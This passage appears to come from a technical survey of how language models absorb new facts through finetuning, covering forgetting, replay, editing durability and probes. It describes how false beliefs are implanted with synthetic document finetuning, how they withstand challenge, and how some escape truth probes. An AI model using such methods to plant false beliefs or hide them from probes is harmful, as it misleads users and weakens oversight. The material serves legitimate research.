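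The model answered nearly all the reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but almost none after it was finetuned on them. Random guessing among the four names would have scored 25%. The finetuned model did worse because it always chose names that had been prediction targets in training, regardless of the description.

The gap between finetuning and prompting was smaller for syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should infer that all troff are yomp. Finetuning gave better results than chance, perhaps because some valid conclusions are worded like the premises, but putting the premises in the prompt worked much better.

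Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger dataset about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with invented ones. Finetuning on it did produce some correct reversals, but other facts in the dataset could support the same conclusions, so the model didn't have to rely on reversing one statement. When the only fact given in training about a category was its parent category, inferences were difficult even with the training data in the prompt, so the way the model stored the facts can't explain the difficulty.

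Since models reason better from facts in the prompt, a developer can have a model draw inferences that way first and then train it on the results. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to work out what each document implied in light of all the others. Finetuning on the original and generated text often worked as well as putting the facts in the prompt, or better. Deductive closure training, an earlier method by Akyürek and colleagues, also generates inferences from training documents.

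Training on generated inferences teaches the model those particular conclusions, not how to draw new ones. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of facts but generated inferences for only one. On the other set, the model did no better than with plain finetuning.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reaching correct answers through written reasoning worked better. When the model writes out a fact it remembers, that fact enters the context, where the model can combine it with the next one. On syllogisms, this worked almost as well as putting all the facts in the prompt, and it also worked on the set of facts left out of the reasoning training.

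Pure reversals remained difficult. When asked to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model listed one name after another, recalled what each person was known for, and rejected many candidates, including an architect and a hoverboard racer. Each check uses the fact in its original direction. The strategy works only if the model produces the right name, and the researchers had trained it to produce random names from a list of 120. An open question about a real person has far more candidates. Still, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, with some of the largest gains on reverse questions.

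### The Knowledge Update Playground

These experiments mostly used short, artificial statements. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, built a more realistic test, the Knowledge Update Playground. They chose 1,000 well-known entities, such as companies and festivals, and had GPT-4o invent a plausible change to each. They kept only changes where the models to be tested accepted the old fact and rejected the new one. GPT-4o then wrote five news articles about each change. The training text, which also included real news about the same entities, came to about 56 million tokens.

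Direct questions are about the change itself. One multiple-choice test offers the new fact with three false alternatives, and another includes the old fact among the options. Indirect questions don't mention the entity that changed, but a natural answer would involve it. For example, a model that has learned that H&M has left Russia may still recommend H&M to someone shopping in Moscow.

Li and Goyal trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with one pass over the text. They compared plain continued pretraining, the same training with rephrased articles added, and their own method, memory conditioned training. Before training, the model writes a Wikipedia-style article about each entity from what it already knows. A piece of this "memory" then goes in front of each training text about the entity. If the memory takes up the first $m$ tokens, the loss covers only the rest:

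$$-\sum_{n=m+1}^{N}\log P(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

The model thus learns the new fact as a continuation of its old knowledge. At test time it first writes down what it remembers and then answers, which recreates a similar context. In effect, the method accepts context reliance and trains the model to supply the context itself. The table shows accuracy on direct questions when every model writes before answering:

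| Training | Llama, false options | Llama, old fact included | Mistral, false options | Mistral, old fact included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 3.3% | 26.4% | 2.7% |
| Continued pretraining | 41.5% | 17.3% | 34.5% | 4.2% |
| With rephrased articles | 41.1% | 19.7% | 58.9% | 40.4% |
| Memory conditioned | 60.7% | 45.1% | 71.0% | 34.5% |

Memory conditioned training did best on three of the four tests. Most of its advantage depends on the writing step. Without that step, Llama's scores fell to 30.1% and 7.6%. Even with the step, both models chose the old fact at least as often as the new one. Retrieval scored 93.0% against false options and 74.5% to 82.2% when the old fact was among the options.

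On the indirect questions, Li and Goyal recorded whether each answer implied the new fact, the old fact or neither:

| Model and method | New fact | Old fact | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, continued pretraining | 0.5% | 84.8% | 14.7% |
| Llama, rephrased articles | 0.3% | 77.7% | 22.0% |
| Llama, memory conditioned | 0.8% | 83.2% | 16.0% |
| Mistral, continued pretraining | 1.1% | 80.2% | 18.7% |
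| Mistral, rephrased articles | 3.0% | 80.3% | 16.7% |
| Mistral, memory conditioned | 1.8% | 78.5% | 19.7% |
| Retrieved passages in the prompt | 16.8% | 66.2% | 17.0% |
| Correct passages in the prompt | 69.6% | 25.5% | 4.8% |

Li and Goyal summarize the trained models' accuracy as below 2%, although Mistral reached 3.0% with rephrased articles. There were only 60 of these questions, so the differences between training methods mean little.

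The low scores also understate what the models got right. In one update, the Edinburgh International Science Festival gave up private sponsorship, and the models then had to list the events that the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors. A correct list would omit the festival, so it could count as "neither". The share of answers that imply the old fact is more informative, and it is still about 80%.

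The question also starts from the sponsor, whereas the articles report a change at the festival. The model has to recall which festival the firm used to sponsor, then what has happened to that festival since. This combines a reversal with an inference, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. Retrieval has a similar problem, because a search for the sponsor may not find articles about the festival.

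### Loss, data and test

The left-to-right loss is a direct cause of the failure on pure reversals because it gives the model no practice at predicting the name from the description. Objectives that include this practice restore much of the missing accuracy. Models trained with the left-to-right loss have learned to reverse facts, but this required thousands of reversed examples and entities named by a single symbol rather than several tokens.

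The loss is less clearly the cause of the failure to combine facts, which MQuAKE also tests. If two premises are in separate documents, masking words in either one doesn't put them in the same context. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested masking only on reversals, so whether it would help models combine facts is an open question.

Scarce data explains part of both failures. Pretraining data often states an important fact in both orders, along with many of its consequences, while five articles about a change must counteract all the earlier text about how things were before. But more text helps only if it adds the missing order or consequences. Berglund and colleagues' 30 paraphrases per fact left reversed recall at zero because none changed the order, and rephrased news articles barely changed performance on the indirect questions.

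Multiple-choice questions can make a model look better at reversal than it is, and the Playground's indirect questions can make an update look worse than it is. Even with the correct passages in the prompt, models failed to give the new fact about 30% of the time, so the update can't be responsible for every error. But the drop from about 70% with the passages to 3% or less after an update is too large for the test to explain. It is evidence against the strong version of the argument, which implies that a model would reason with new facts as well as it does with old ones.

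## Forgetting, false answers and how long an update lasts

An update also affects knowledge unrelated to the new text. The model may forget old facts or start stating false ones, and later training may erase the update itself. The damage depends partly on when training stops, and the training loss is a poor guide for choosing that point.

### Recall can fall while the loss improves

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested models after every pass over new documents instead of only at the end. They chose 100 people and places, found the Wikipedia pages in an open pretraining collection that mention them most, and replaced each page with its version from January 2025. They trained two Llama models and OLMo 7B on the resulting 9,171 documents for ten passes, using LoRA. After each pass, the models answered ten questions about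 each person or place. The score is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response.

Perplexity fell steadily, but recall went up and down. OLMo's recall reached 49% after two passes and then declined. To see whether longer training would help, Mousavi and colleagues trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model for 100 passes on only the 100 main pages. Recall peaked at 37% to 38% after three to five passes, then fell to between 20% and 23% and stayed there, below the model's average of about 30% before this training.

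Some of this fall probably has a cause other than lost knowledge. The model was instruction-tuned but then trained on plain text, so it may have partly lost the habit of answering questions. Its accuracy on general multiple-choice tests dropped from 50% to below 30%, close to guessing, within ten passes. Putting the correct page in its prompt after 100 passes would show how much of the fall has this cause. Saito and colleagues also trained for about 100 passes, and recall of opening sentences still improved when they doubled the number of passes, but they had mixed practice questions into the training.

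The loss measures only how well the model predicts the new text when given the true preceding tokens, so it doesn't show how the model answers a short question or what happens to its other knowledge. Once the model has nearly memorized the text, further training steps barely lower the loss but still change the weights. A developer who keeps the version with the lowest loss will therefore tend to keep one that has trained for too long.

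Mousavi and colleagues recommend tracking recall on test questions instead. This is better, but someone has to write the questions, and no single stopping point suits every fact. The researchers counted a person or place as learned when recall reached 60%, and models repeatedly learned some of them in one training pass and forgot them in a later one.

They also conclude that the strongest predictor of learning is how often a person or place appeared in pretraining. Several rare ones never reached 60% in any model. But average recall, in percent, tells a different story:

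| Model | Common, before | Common, best result | Rare, before | Rare, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 49 | 56 | 33 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 63 | 44 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38 | 50 | 22 | 33 |

Both groups gain about the same amount, but the rare names start 16 points lower, so fewer of them exceed 60%. Frequency in pretraining therefore predicts how much a model knows after an update better than it predicts how much the update adds. Even the "rare" names appeared in at least 1,000 pretraining documents, so these results provide little evidence about obscure subjects.

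### Why replay works better than a penalty

Two ways to limit forgetting are to penalize moving away from the old model and to mix old text into the training, which is called replay. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compares them mathematically, using a one-layer transformer much like the one in Zhou and colleagues' theorem. In this transformer, each token gives some support to each possible answer.

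With enough training, that support settles at values that depend on how often the token and the answer occur together in the training data. If a model trains only on new text, it ends up in the same place whatever it knew before. Replay changes the data, and so changes where training ends. If $\alpha$ is the share of new text, the answers that follow a token have the distribution

$$P = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{new}}$$

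The support depends on logarithms of frequencies, which suggests why a little replay could have a large effect. Cutting an old answer's frequency from 50% to 10% lowers the logarithm by 1.6, but the logarithm falls without limit as the frequency approaches zero.

A typical penalty adds this term to the loss on the new text:

$$\frac{k}{2}\sum_j c_j\,\bigl(\theta_j-\theta_j^{\text{old}}\bigr)^2$$

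Here $\theta_j^{\text{old}}$ is a weight's value before the update, $c_j$ is its estimated importance and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. Such a penalty can change where forgetting ends as well as slow it. For example, suppose a single weight has an old value of 0 and the loss on new text is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$. Training without the penalty ends at $\theta = 1$, but with the penalty it ends at $\theta = 1/(1+kc)$, which is halfway between the old value and 1 if $kc = 1$. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty slows forgetting without changing where it ends is therefore too strong as a general claim.

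Their conclusion also requires that many of the weights behind a fact have an importance near zero, so that the penalty leaves them free to change. This is plausible, since no single weight matters much to most facts. It also agrees with their experiment on invented biographies, in which elastic weight consolidation, a well-known penalty, delayed forgetting but left the model with no more of its old knowledge at the end than it had without the penalty.

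Developers often don't have the original pretraining data, so they may have the old model write the replay text itself. Wang and colleagues developed a method, STOC, that finds the fragments of the new text to which the model pays most attention and uses them as prompts. They compared it with random fragments and with LAMOL, an older method that prompts the model with special tokens. The table shows how often Pythia-160M, a small model, gave the correct first token for old facts:

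| Replay text | 50% new text | 80% new text | 90% new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random fragments | 19.0% | 16.6% | 11.0% |
| LAMOL | 21.0% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| STOC | 55.9% | 49.8% | 22.0% |
| STOC, first six layers frozen | 59.1% | 55.7% | 44.8% |

They write that 10% replay preserves a substantial amount of old knowledge. The same kind of model scored about 94% after pretraining on varied biographies, so these figures support that claim only when part of the model is frozen. The theory assumes that replay reproduces the old facts accurately, but text written by a small model may not. Coverage also matters, since replaying one biography of every person caused less forgetting than replaying two biographies of half of them.

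If replay mainly changes where training ends, that would also explain why it didn't prevent the initial drop in old knowledge in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments.

### Penalizing changes in output

A penalty can apply to a model's predictions instead of its weights. Mousavi and colleagues penalized differences from the original model's predictions on the new documents. The model kept its general abilities but learned almost nothing, probably because the penalty covered every token, including those that stated the new facts.

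*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) avoids this conflict by leaving the new answer out of the penalty. At each answer token, its loss compares the old and new probabilities of all the other possible tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. At each prompt token, it compares the full predictions. It also stops rewarding increases in the new answer's probability once that reaches 85%. The ordinary loss keeps rewarding higher probabilities, and it can raise them by lowering those of the alternatives in ways that also affect unrelated prompts.

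They tested this after 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, with the improved finetuning method of Yang and colleagues, the group that compared editing methods, as a baseline. Locality here measures how well the model's answers to unrelated questions match its answers before editing:

| Dataset and method | Edit success | Rephrased questions | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Yang and colleagues' finetuning | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
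| CounterFact, KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 |
| ZsRE, Yang and colleagues' finetuning | 99.9 | 89.2 | 51.2 |
| ZsRE, KLOD | 99.9 | 86.9 | 86.5 |

The baseline's locality of 1.9 seriously qualifies finetuning's good results elsewhere. On ZsRE, the same method left average general ability unchanged at 62.1 but changed about half of the unrelated answers, so general tests can miss this kind of damage. These scores use teacher forcing, which inflates them.

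KLOD can't be applied directly to raw text, because its edits are prompts with short answers. In a raw-text update, every token is a training target, so a developer using KLOD would have to decide which tokens carry the new facts. COIN's consistency loss avoids that choice by penalizing changes to a layer's output on ordinary Wikipedia text.

### Old facts that come back

A model that stops giving an old answer may still have it in its weights. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. Each attribute, such as hometown, had separate sets of possible answers for the two groups. They then finetuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's sets.

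Recall of the facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, although group A never appeared in training again, and then declined slowly and permanently. When the new people's answers came from both sets, recall declined slowly without the initial collapse and recovery.

The collapse comes from what the facts have in common. Questions about hometowns produce similar key vectors whoever they are about, so a gradient step on one person shifts the hidden states for everyone. If a share $\rho$ of each key is common to all facts, the hidden state $h_a$ for an old fact changes approximately as

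$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\rho\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' hidden states. At first, all the new facts push in the same direction, toward the new set of answers. Suppose the correct old answer has a logit of 5 and the best answer from the new set has 3. A shift that adds 4 to every answer in the new set makes the model answer wrongly, but the correct answer still ranks first within its own set.

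The recovery depends on normalization, which keeps the hidden state at a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. Once the model has learned which answer belongs to which new person, the shift interferes with telling these people apart, and training reverses it. Separately, the slow decline occurs because changes specific to each fact keep accumulating. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the old facts' logits, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

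They then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, on facts from CounterFact that it already knew. In one run they finetuned it on invented people with random employers, cities and languages, and in another on real products whose manufacturers it didn't know. Recall of the old facts fell in both runs. Recall later recovered in the run with invented people, but it never recovered in the run with real products, even after the model had learned every new fact.

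Palit and colleagues attribute this difference to how much a name reveals about the answer. A car's name suggests that a carmaker made it, so the shared shift keeps helping the model choose an answer and training doesn't reverse it. An invented person's name gives no clue to a randomly chosen employer. The explanation fits their theory, but the two kinds of facts differ in other ways, and the experiments covered only one pretrained model.

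Much of the knowledge was still there in both cases. Removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest direction also erased some of the new knowledge. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the repaired version knew more old facts than an ordinary finetuned version that was equally accurate on the new ones.

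Most real updates probably resemble the products more than the invented people, because names and context usually suggest the kind of answer to expect. Waiting for old facts to return is therefore a poor plan. Stopping early is also risky, because the collapse comes before the model has learned much of the new material. A developer who stops when recall of new facts peaks should also test recall of the old ones at that point.

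### Reviewing old text on a schedule

Replay usually draws old examples at random. *When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) instead schedules them with SuperMemo-2, a flashcard algorithm. Each time the model trains on an example, old or new, the method converts the model's perplexity on that text into a grade from 0 to 5. A grade below 3 brings the example back at the next step. Higher grades lengthen the gap, so an example with perfect grades returns after gaps of 1, 6, 17 and then 50 steps.

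They trained two models on changes to Wikipedia, with at most 20% of each batch reserved for old text, and tested them with multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Training | TinyLlama 1.1B, old facts | TinyLlama 1.1B, new facts | Llama 3.2 3B, old facts | Llama 3.2 3B, new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 13.1 | 50.2 | About 40 |
| New text only | 11.7 | 17.0 | 43.0 | 42.4 |
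| Random replay | 25.2 | 13.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| Replay of the hardest examples | 27.4 | 38.8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Scheduled replay | 49.0 | About 20 | 51.6 | About 42 |

Scheduled replay kept the most old knowledge in both models and took only 3.5% longer than random replay. But the TinyLlama results are hard to trust. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score of 11.7% suggests that the model often failed to choose an option. The benefit also appeared at only one setting. Scheduled replay scored about 49% on old facts with 20% old text, but 24% with 5% and 23% with 35%. If the method works by refreshing old knowledge, adding more old text shouldn't lower the score so much.

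The larger model's results look more normal, though scheduled replay beats random replay by only about five points, and each score is uncertain by about two points. The model's reasoning scores differ far more. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored 77.6% before training, 38.8% after training on new text only, 6.8% with random replay and 76.7% with scheduled replay. Atreya and colleagues have not confirmed why random replay did more harm than no replay. They trained the model only once under each condition, and repeated runs would show whether the schedule made the difference.

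The schedule also relies on perplexity, so it can assign a long gap to an example even if the model can't answer questions about it. Grading each example with a short question would fix this but take some extra work.

### False answers after learning unfamiliar facts

Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate about things it used to know. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, finetuned a model on questions and answers, and varied how many answers were new to it. The model learned unfamiliar answers more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more false answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar answers it had learned. Stopping training early avoided much of the harm, because the model had not yet learned most of the unfamiliar answers.

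One explanation is that such training teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. The experiments by Palit and colleagues suggest another, in which the new answers crowd out the old ones. Their experiments on real products are the closer parallel to Gekhman and colleagues' study, which also used real entities. In those experiments, the old answers kept getting worse after the model had learned the new facts. A general tendency to guess wouldn't easily explain why removing one direction from each update restored most of the old answers. But both could happen together, since a model may lose access to facts it had learned and also guess about facts it never learned.

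Gekhman and colleagues trained on questions and answers, so the size of the effect may differ for raw text. The update also doesn't cause every false answer, since Zucchet and colleagues' models were already confidently wrong about people they had never seen.

### Telling real things from invented ones

Synthetic document finetuning can also weaken a model's sense of what exists. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured this with a test from Nutter and colleagues. The test asks whether something is real or fictional, starts the answer with "It is", and compares the probabilities of the next word:

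$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real})+P(\text{fictional})}$$

They used 24 invented names, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, and paired each with a real thing of the same kind. The separation is the average $p(e)$ for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the model can't tell them apart. They tested Qwen3-8B and 25 finetuned copies, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different false claim:

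| | Original model | After synthetic document finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average $p(e)$, real things | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Average $p(e)$, invented things | 0.008 | 0.343 |
| Separation | 0.938 | 0.620 |

The whole drop comes from the invented names, which the finetuned models gave a one-in-three chance of being real. The models doubted real things no more than before. They remained much better at recognizing famous fiction such as Hogwarts, where separation fell from 0.992 to 0.925. Scores on three general tests hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those would have missed the problem.

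A likely cause is that the training documents describe unfamiliar things confidently and in detail, which teaches the model that an unfamiliar name usually belongs to something real. If so, true documents about new companies or discoveries could have the same effect. Repeating the test after training on accurate news would show whether false content or unfamiliar names are responsible.

The damage was smaller, with a separation of 0.842, when Sutradhar and Roger trained one model on about 1,000 facts and put each fact in the prompt before its documents. This model could predict much of a document from the stated fact, so learning the documents may have required less change to its general beliefs. The researchers also mixed in ordinary instructions with the original model's answers, a form of replay that may account for some of the difference.

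### Whether an update survives later training

Developers often finetune a model again after updating it, for example to prepare it for a particular task. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, then finetuned them on unrelated commonsense reasoning questions. MEND uses a separate trained network to compute the change to the weights. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 ZsRE edits:

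| Model and editor | Before finetuning | After LoRA | After full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama-2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Most edits in GPT-J survived finetuning, while most in Llama-2 didn't survive full finetuning. AlphaEdit's edits were often more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this fragility is a side effect of AlphaEdit's safeguard, which confines edits to directions that existing knowledge doesn't depend on. Later training can freely change the weights in those directions because doing so hardly affects the loss.

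Some of the loss may be general damage to the model. On CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one. After AlphaEdit and then full finetuning, Llama-2's success rate was between 48% and 49% whether it had received 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits. A rate near 50% suggests that the model no longer clearly favored either answer, whereas it should have gone back to favoring the old, true answers if finetuning had only undone the edits.

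Finetuning also erased edits when it trained only the unedited layers, and it removed more of them than training all layers did. So a fact can become unavailable even when the weights that an editor changed stay the same, perhaps because the layers before or after them no longer interact with them in the same way.

These results come from locate-then-edit methods and MEND, so the survival rates may not apply to training on raw text. A raw-text update can spread a fact over more layers, which might make it more durable, or store it in a form that depends on the preceding text, which might make it easier to lose. The damage from training unedited layers could affect either kind of update as well as facts from pretraining, so a fair test would put pretrained facts of similar obscurity through the same finetuning.

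The closest evidence on next-token training is Chang and colleagues' forgetting curve for OLMo. If the curve holds from 10 to 1,000 steps after a model's gain on a repeated passage peaks, the model loses about half of its original gain over that range. Those steps were ordinary pretraining rather than finetuning for a task.

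## Whether updated knowledge is integrated or only locally stored

A model that learns from one passage that Marek Edelman worked in London may connect this fact with the rest of what it knows or store it as an isolated answer. Calling such a fact "local" can mean that few weights hold it or that few prompts elicit it, and either can be true without the other. Changing one small matrix could affect answers on many subjects, and an update spread across the whole network might show up only when someone repeats the training question.

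### Where the weights change

Yang and colleagues, who attributed finetuning's poor reputation to how researchers had run it, tested how much the location of an edit matters. In each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they separately finetuned five parts: the whole layer, its attention part, its MLP, the MLP's up-projection matrix, and the MLP's down-projection matrix. This gave 160 edited models, each trained on the same 1,000 ZsRE facts. They repeated the sweep on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

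Edit success was nearly perfect at almost every location, in attention as well as in the MLPs. Location mattered more for the other measures. Accuracy on rephrased questions was highest at about layers 3 to 8, fell in the middle layers and partly recovered at about layers 20 to 25. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP helped with rephrased questions, but training a single MLP matrix did less harm to general abilities, particularly in later layers. The best compromise was to train the down-projection of layer 22 in Llama, the down-projection of layer 6 in Qwen, and all of layer 23 in Mistral.

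If almost any part of a model can store a new fact, then knowing which part stores it reveals little about how the fact connects with the rest of what the model knows. Gradient descent uses whatever weights researchers let it change. Recall also depends on weights that the edit didn't change, since Cheng and colleagues could erase edits by finetuning only the other layers. Testing which prompts elicit the fact is more useful, but the sweep went no further than rephrased questions.

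### Testing how deep a belief goes

Gu, Huang and colleagues, in *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn*, question whether high scores on standard editing tests show a real change in a model's memory, since those tests examine only its output under particular prompts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a broader set of tests. They define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining, and they measure it in three ways:

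- Use: does the model apply the fact in tasks and reasoning that don't ask about it?
- Robustness: does it keep asserting the fact after reflection or argument?
- Representation: do its hidden states for the fact resemble those for true statements?

They implanted 24 claims in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | Syria's government crushed an uprising in December 2024 |
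| Events before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |

Their main method was synthetic document finetuning, which builds on a recipe from Wang and colleagues at Anthropic. For each claim, it works as follows:

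1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background, evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then propose specific documents of each type and write them. The model also critiques and revises every document. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
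3. Put a short marker in front of each document and leave the marker out of the loss. Mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts.
4. Finetune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture with a pretraining-style loss, using LoRA.

The marker and the web texts make the model less likely to mention the claim in unrelated conversations. Otherwise, this is much like a raw-text update, but with tens of thousands of texts instead of one.

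Slocum and colleagues compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), and the researchers used the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they turned each clause of the description into a separate edit.

### Using an implanted claim

One egregious claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model used this claim, the researchers gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, describing the temperature safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. The budget depends on the claim only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers discarded answers that didn't clearly fit either.

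Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on these tests, though less well on egregious claims. AlphaEdit, which was designed for single facts, did badly. A clause such as "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and adding the missing words puts extra text into the key vector under which AlphaEdit stores the fact. Slocum and colleagues also tried many more rewordings of each clause, but this didn't consistently help, so a shortage of edits probably didn't cause the poor results.

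The scores for events after the training data ends are harder to interpret. The researchers built these claims by reversing surprising real events, so the model often treated the false version as more likely even before it was trained on the claims. Before that training, the model also declined to answer about half of the direct questions about these events, and the scores exclude these refusals. Claims about earlier events are better evidence, because training had to override something the model had already learned.

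The variety of the training documents strongly affects how well a model can apply a claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at applying the claim elsewhere.

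As with EntiGraph, it is unclear whether the variety itself helps or whether varied documents state more of the consequences, which the model then recalls. Recall doesn't easily explain some results, such as the effect of the false law of gravity on the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. To separate the explanations, researchers could choose a consequence, remove every training document that mentions it, and test whether the model still infers it.

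### Claims under pressure

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the model that its finetuning had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They separately asked it to find the errors in a text supporting the claim. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

When challenged, prompted models often abandoned the false claim, and AlphaEdit's edits also failed. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept the claim unless it was egregiously false. For example, one model was trained to believe that Kansas voters had passed the abortion amendment, which 59% of them actually rejected. When challenged, it defended the false result by citing unexpectedly high turnout in rural counties.

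More reasoning made little difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six of the claims and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. They point out that developers may not have trained current models to question their own beliefs, so the result may not hold for future models.

The models don't seem to have accepted the claims by weighing the evidence for them. Their belief didn't depend on whether the documents attributed the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none. In another experiment, every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened belief only in egregious claims, even though the model, when asked, could recognize that the documents were false.

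This weakens one supposed advantage of raw text, that a passage can include who reported a claim and why. It also supports Hase and colleagues' doubt that gradient steps trigger a rational process of belief revision. A model can apparently learn to apply a claim across many subjects without assessing whether it is credible.

The context of training can affect when a model asserts a claim. A model trained on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true no longer asserted it once the instruction was removed. It had learned to act on the claim only while pretending. Training on a single passage might similarly teach a model what that passage contains without teaching it to use those facts elsewhere.

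### What a linear probe can show

Answers can't fully show whether a model treats a claim as true, so Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes on its hidden states. For a hidden state $h$, such a probe calculates

$$P(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $b$ so that true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities. If this works on new subjects, the hidden states contain something that tends to accompany truth and that a weighted sum can detect.

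The standard probe learned from 200 true and false statements about general knowledge, such as whether a named organization was a company. When applied to models trained on synthetic documents, it usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for egregious claims. But it gave similar results for prompted models, which often abandoned the claim when challenged. The probe can therefore classify a claim as true even if the model will not defend it.

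In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B. They added 20 topics on which they had not trained the model, then looked for a single direction that separated truth from falsehood across all 60. They trained each probe on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Including implanted true facts made it harder for a probe to succeed merely by detecting synthetic training.

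These probes identified most of the implanted false facts as false. They missed all of the synthetic-document claims about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the probes' training, the probes detected more of the claims about earlier events but still missed some.

Finding a difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe may have been detecting the documents' style rather than a judgment about truth. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than ordinary web text, and part of the probe's direction corresponded to how normal or unusual something seemed. Another part corresponded to hypothetical scenarios.

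Failing to find a difference is also limited evidence. These probes examined one layer of a fairly small model, and a linear test could miss a more complicated difference. For events after the training data ended, the model had no contrary information, so there may have been nothing to mark as false. In that case, the result shows that the new claim didn't conflict with what the model already knew, but not that it was integrated with that knowledge.

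A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To test this, researchers would need to shift the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether answers in different tasks changed as expected. If only the answers to true-or-false questions changed, the direction would have a narrower effect than its name implies.

### Looking for internal signs of falsity

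Sutradhar and Roger used a different readout, called the Jacobian lens, which doesn't require examples labeled true and false. It translates a middle layer's hidden state into the tokens that this state makes likelier in the model's output:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $J_\ell$ estimates how changes in that state affect the final one. The model's normalization and output matrix $U$ then turn the result into a score for every token. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. If a model repeats a claim it represents as false, such words might appear in the readout even when its answer shows no doubt.

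They tested Qwen3-8B at the point where it had just read a stated fact in its prompt. The table gives the average number of falsity words among the top ten, over layers 16 to 28:

| Model | Statement in the prompt | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False fact | 0.534 |
| Original | True fact | 0.007 |
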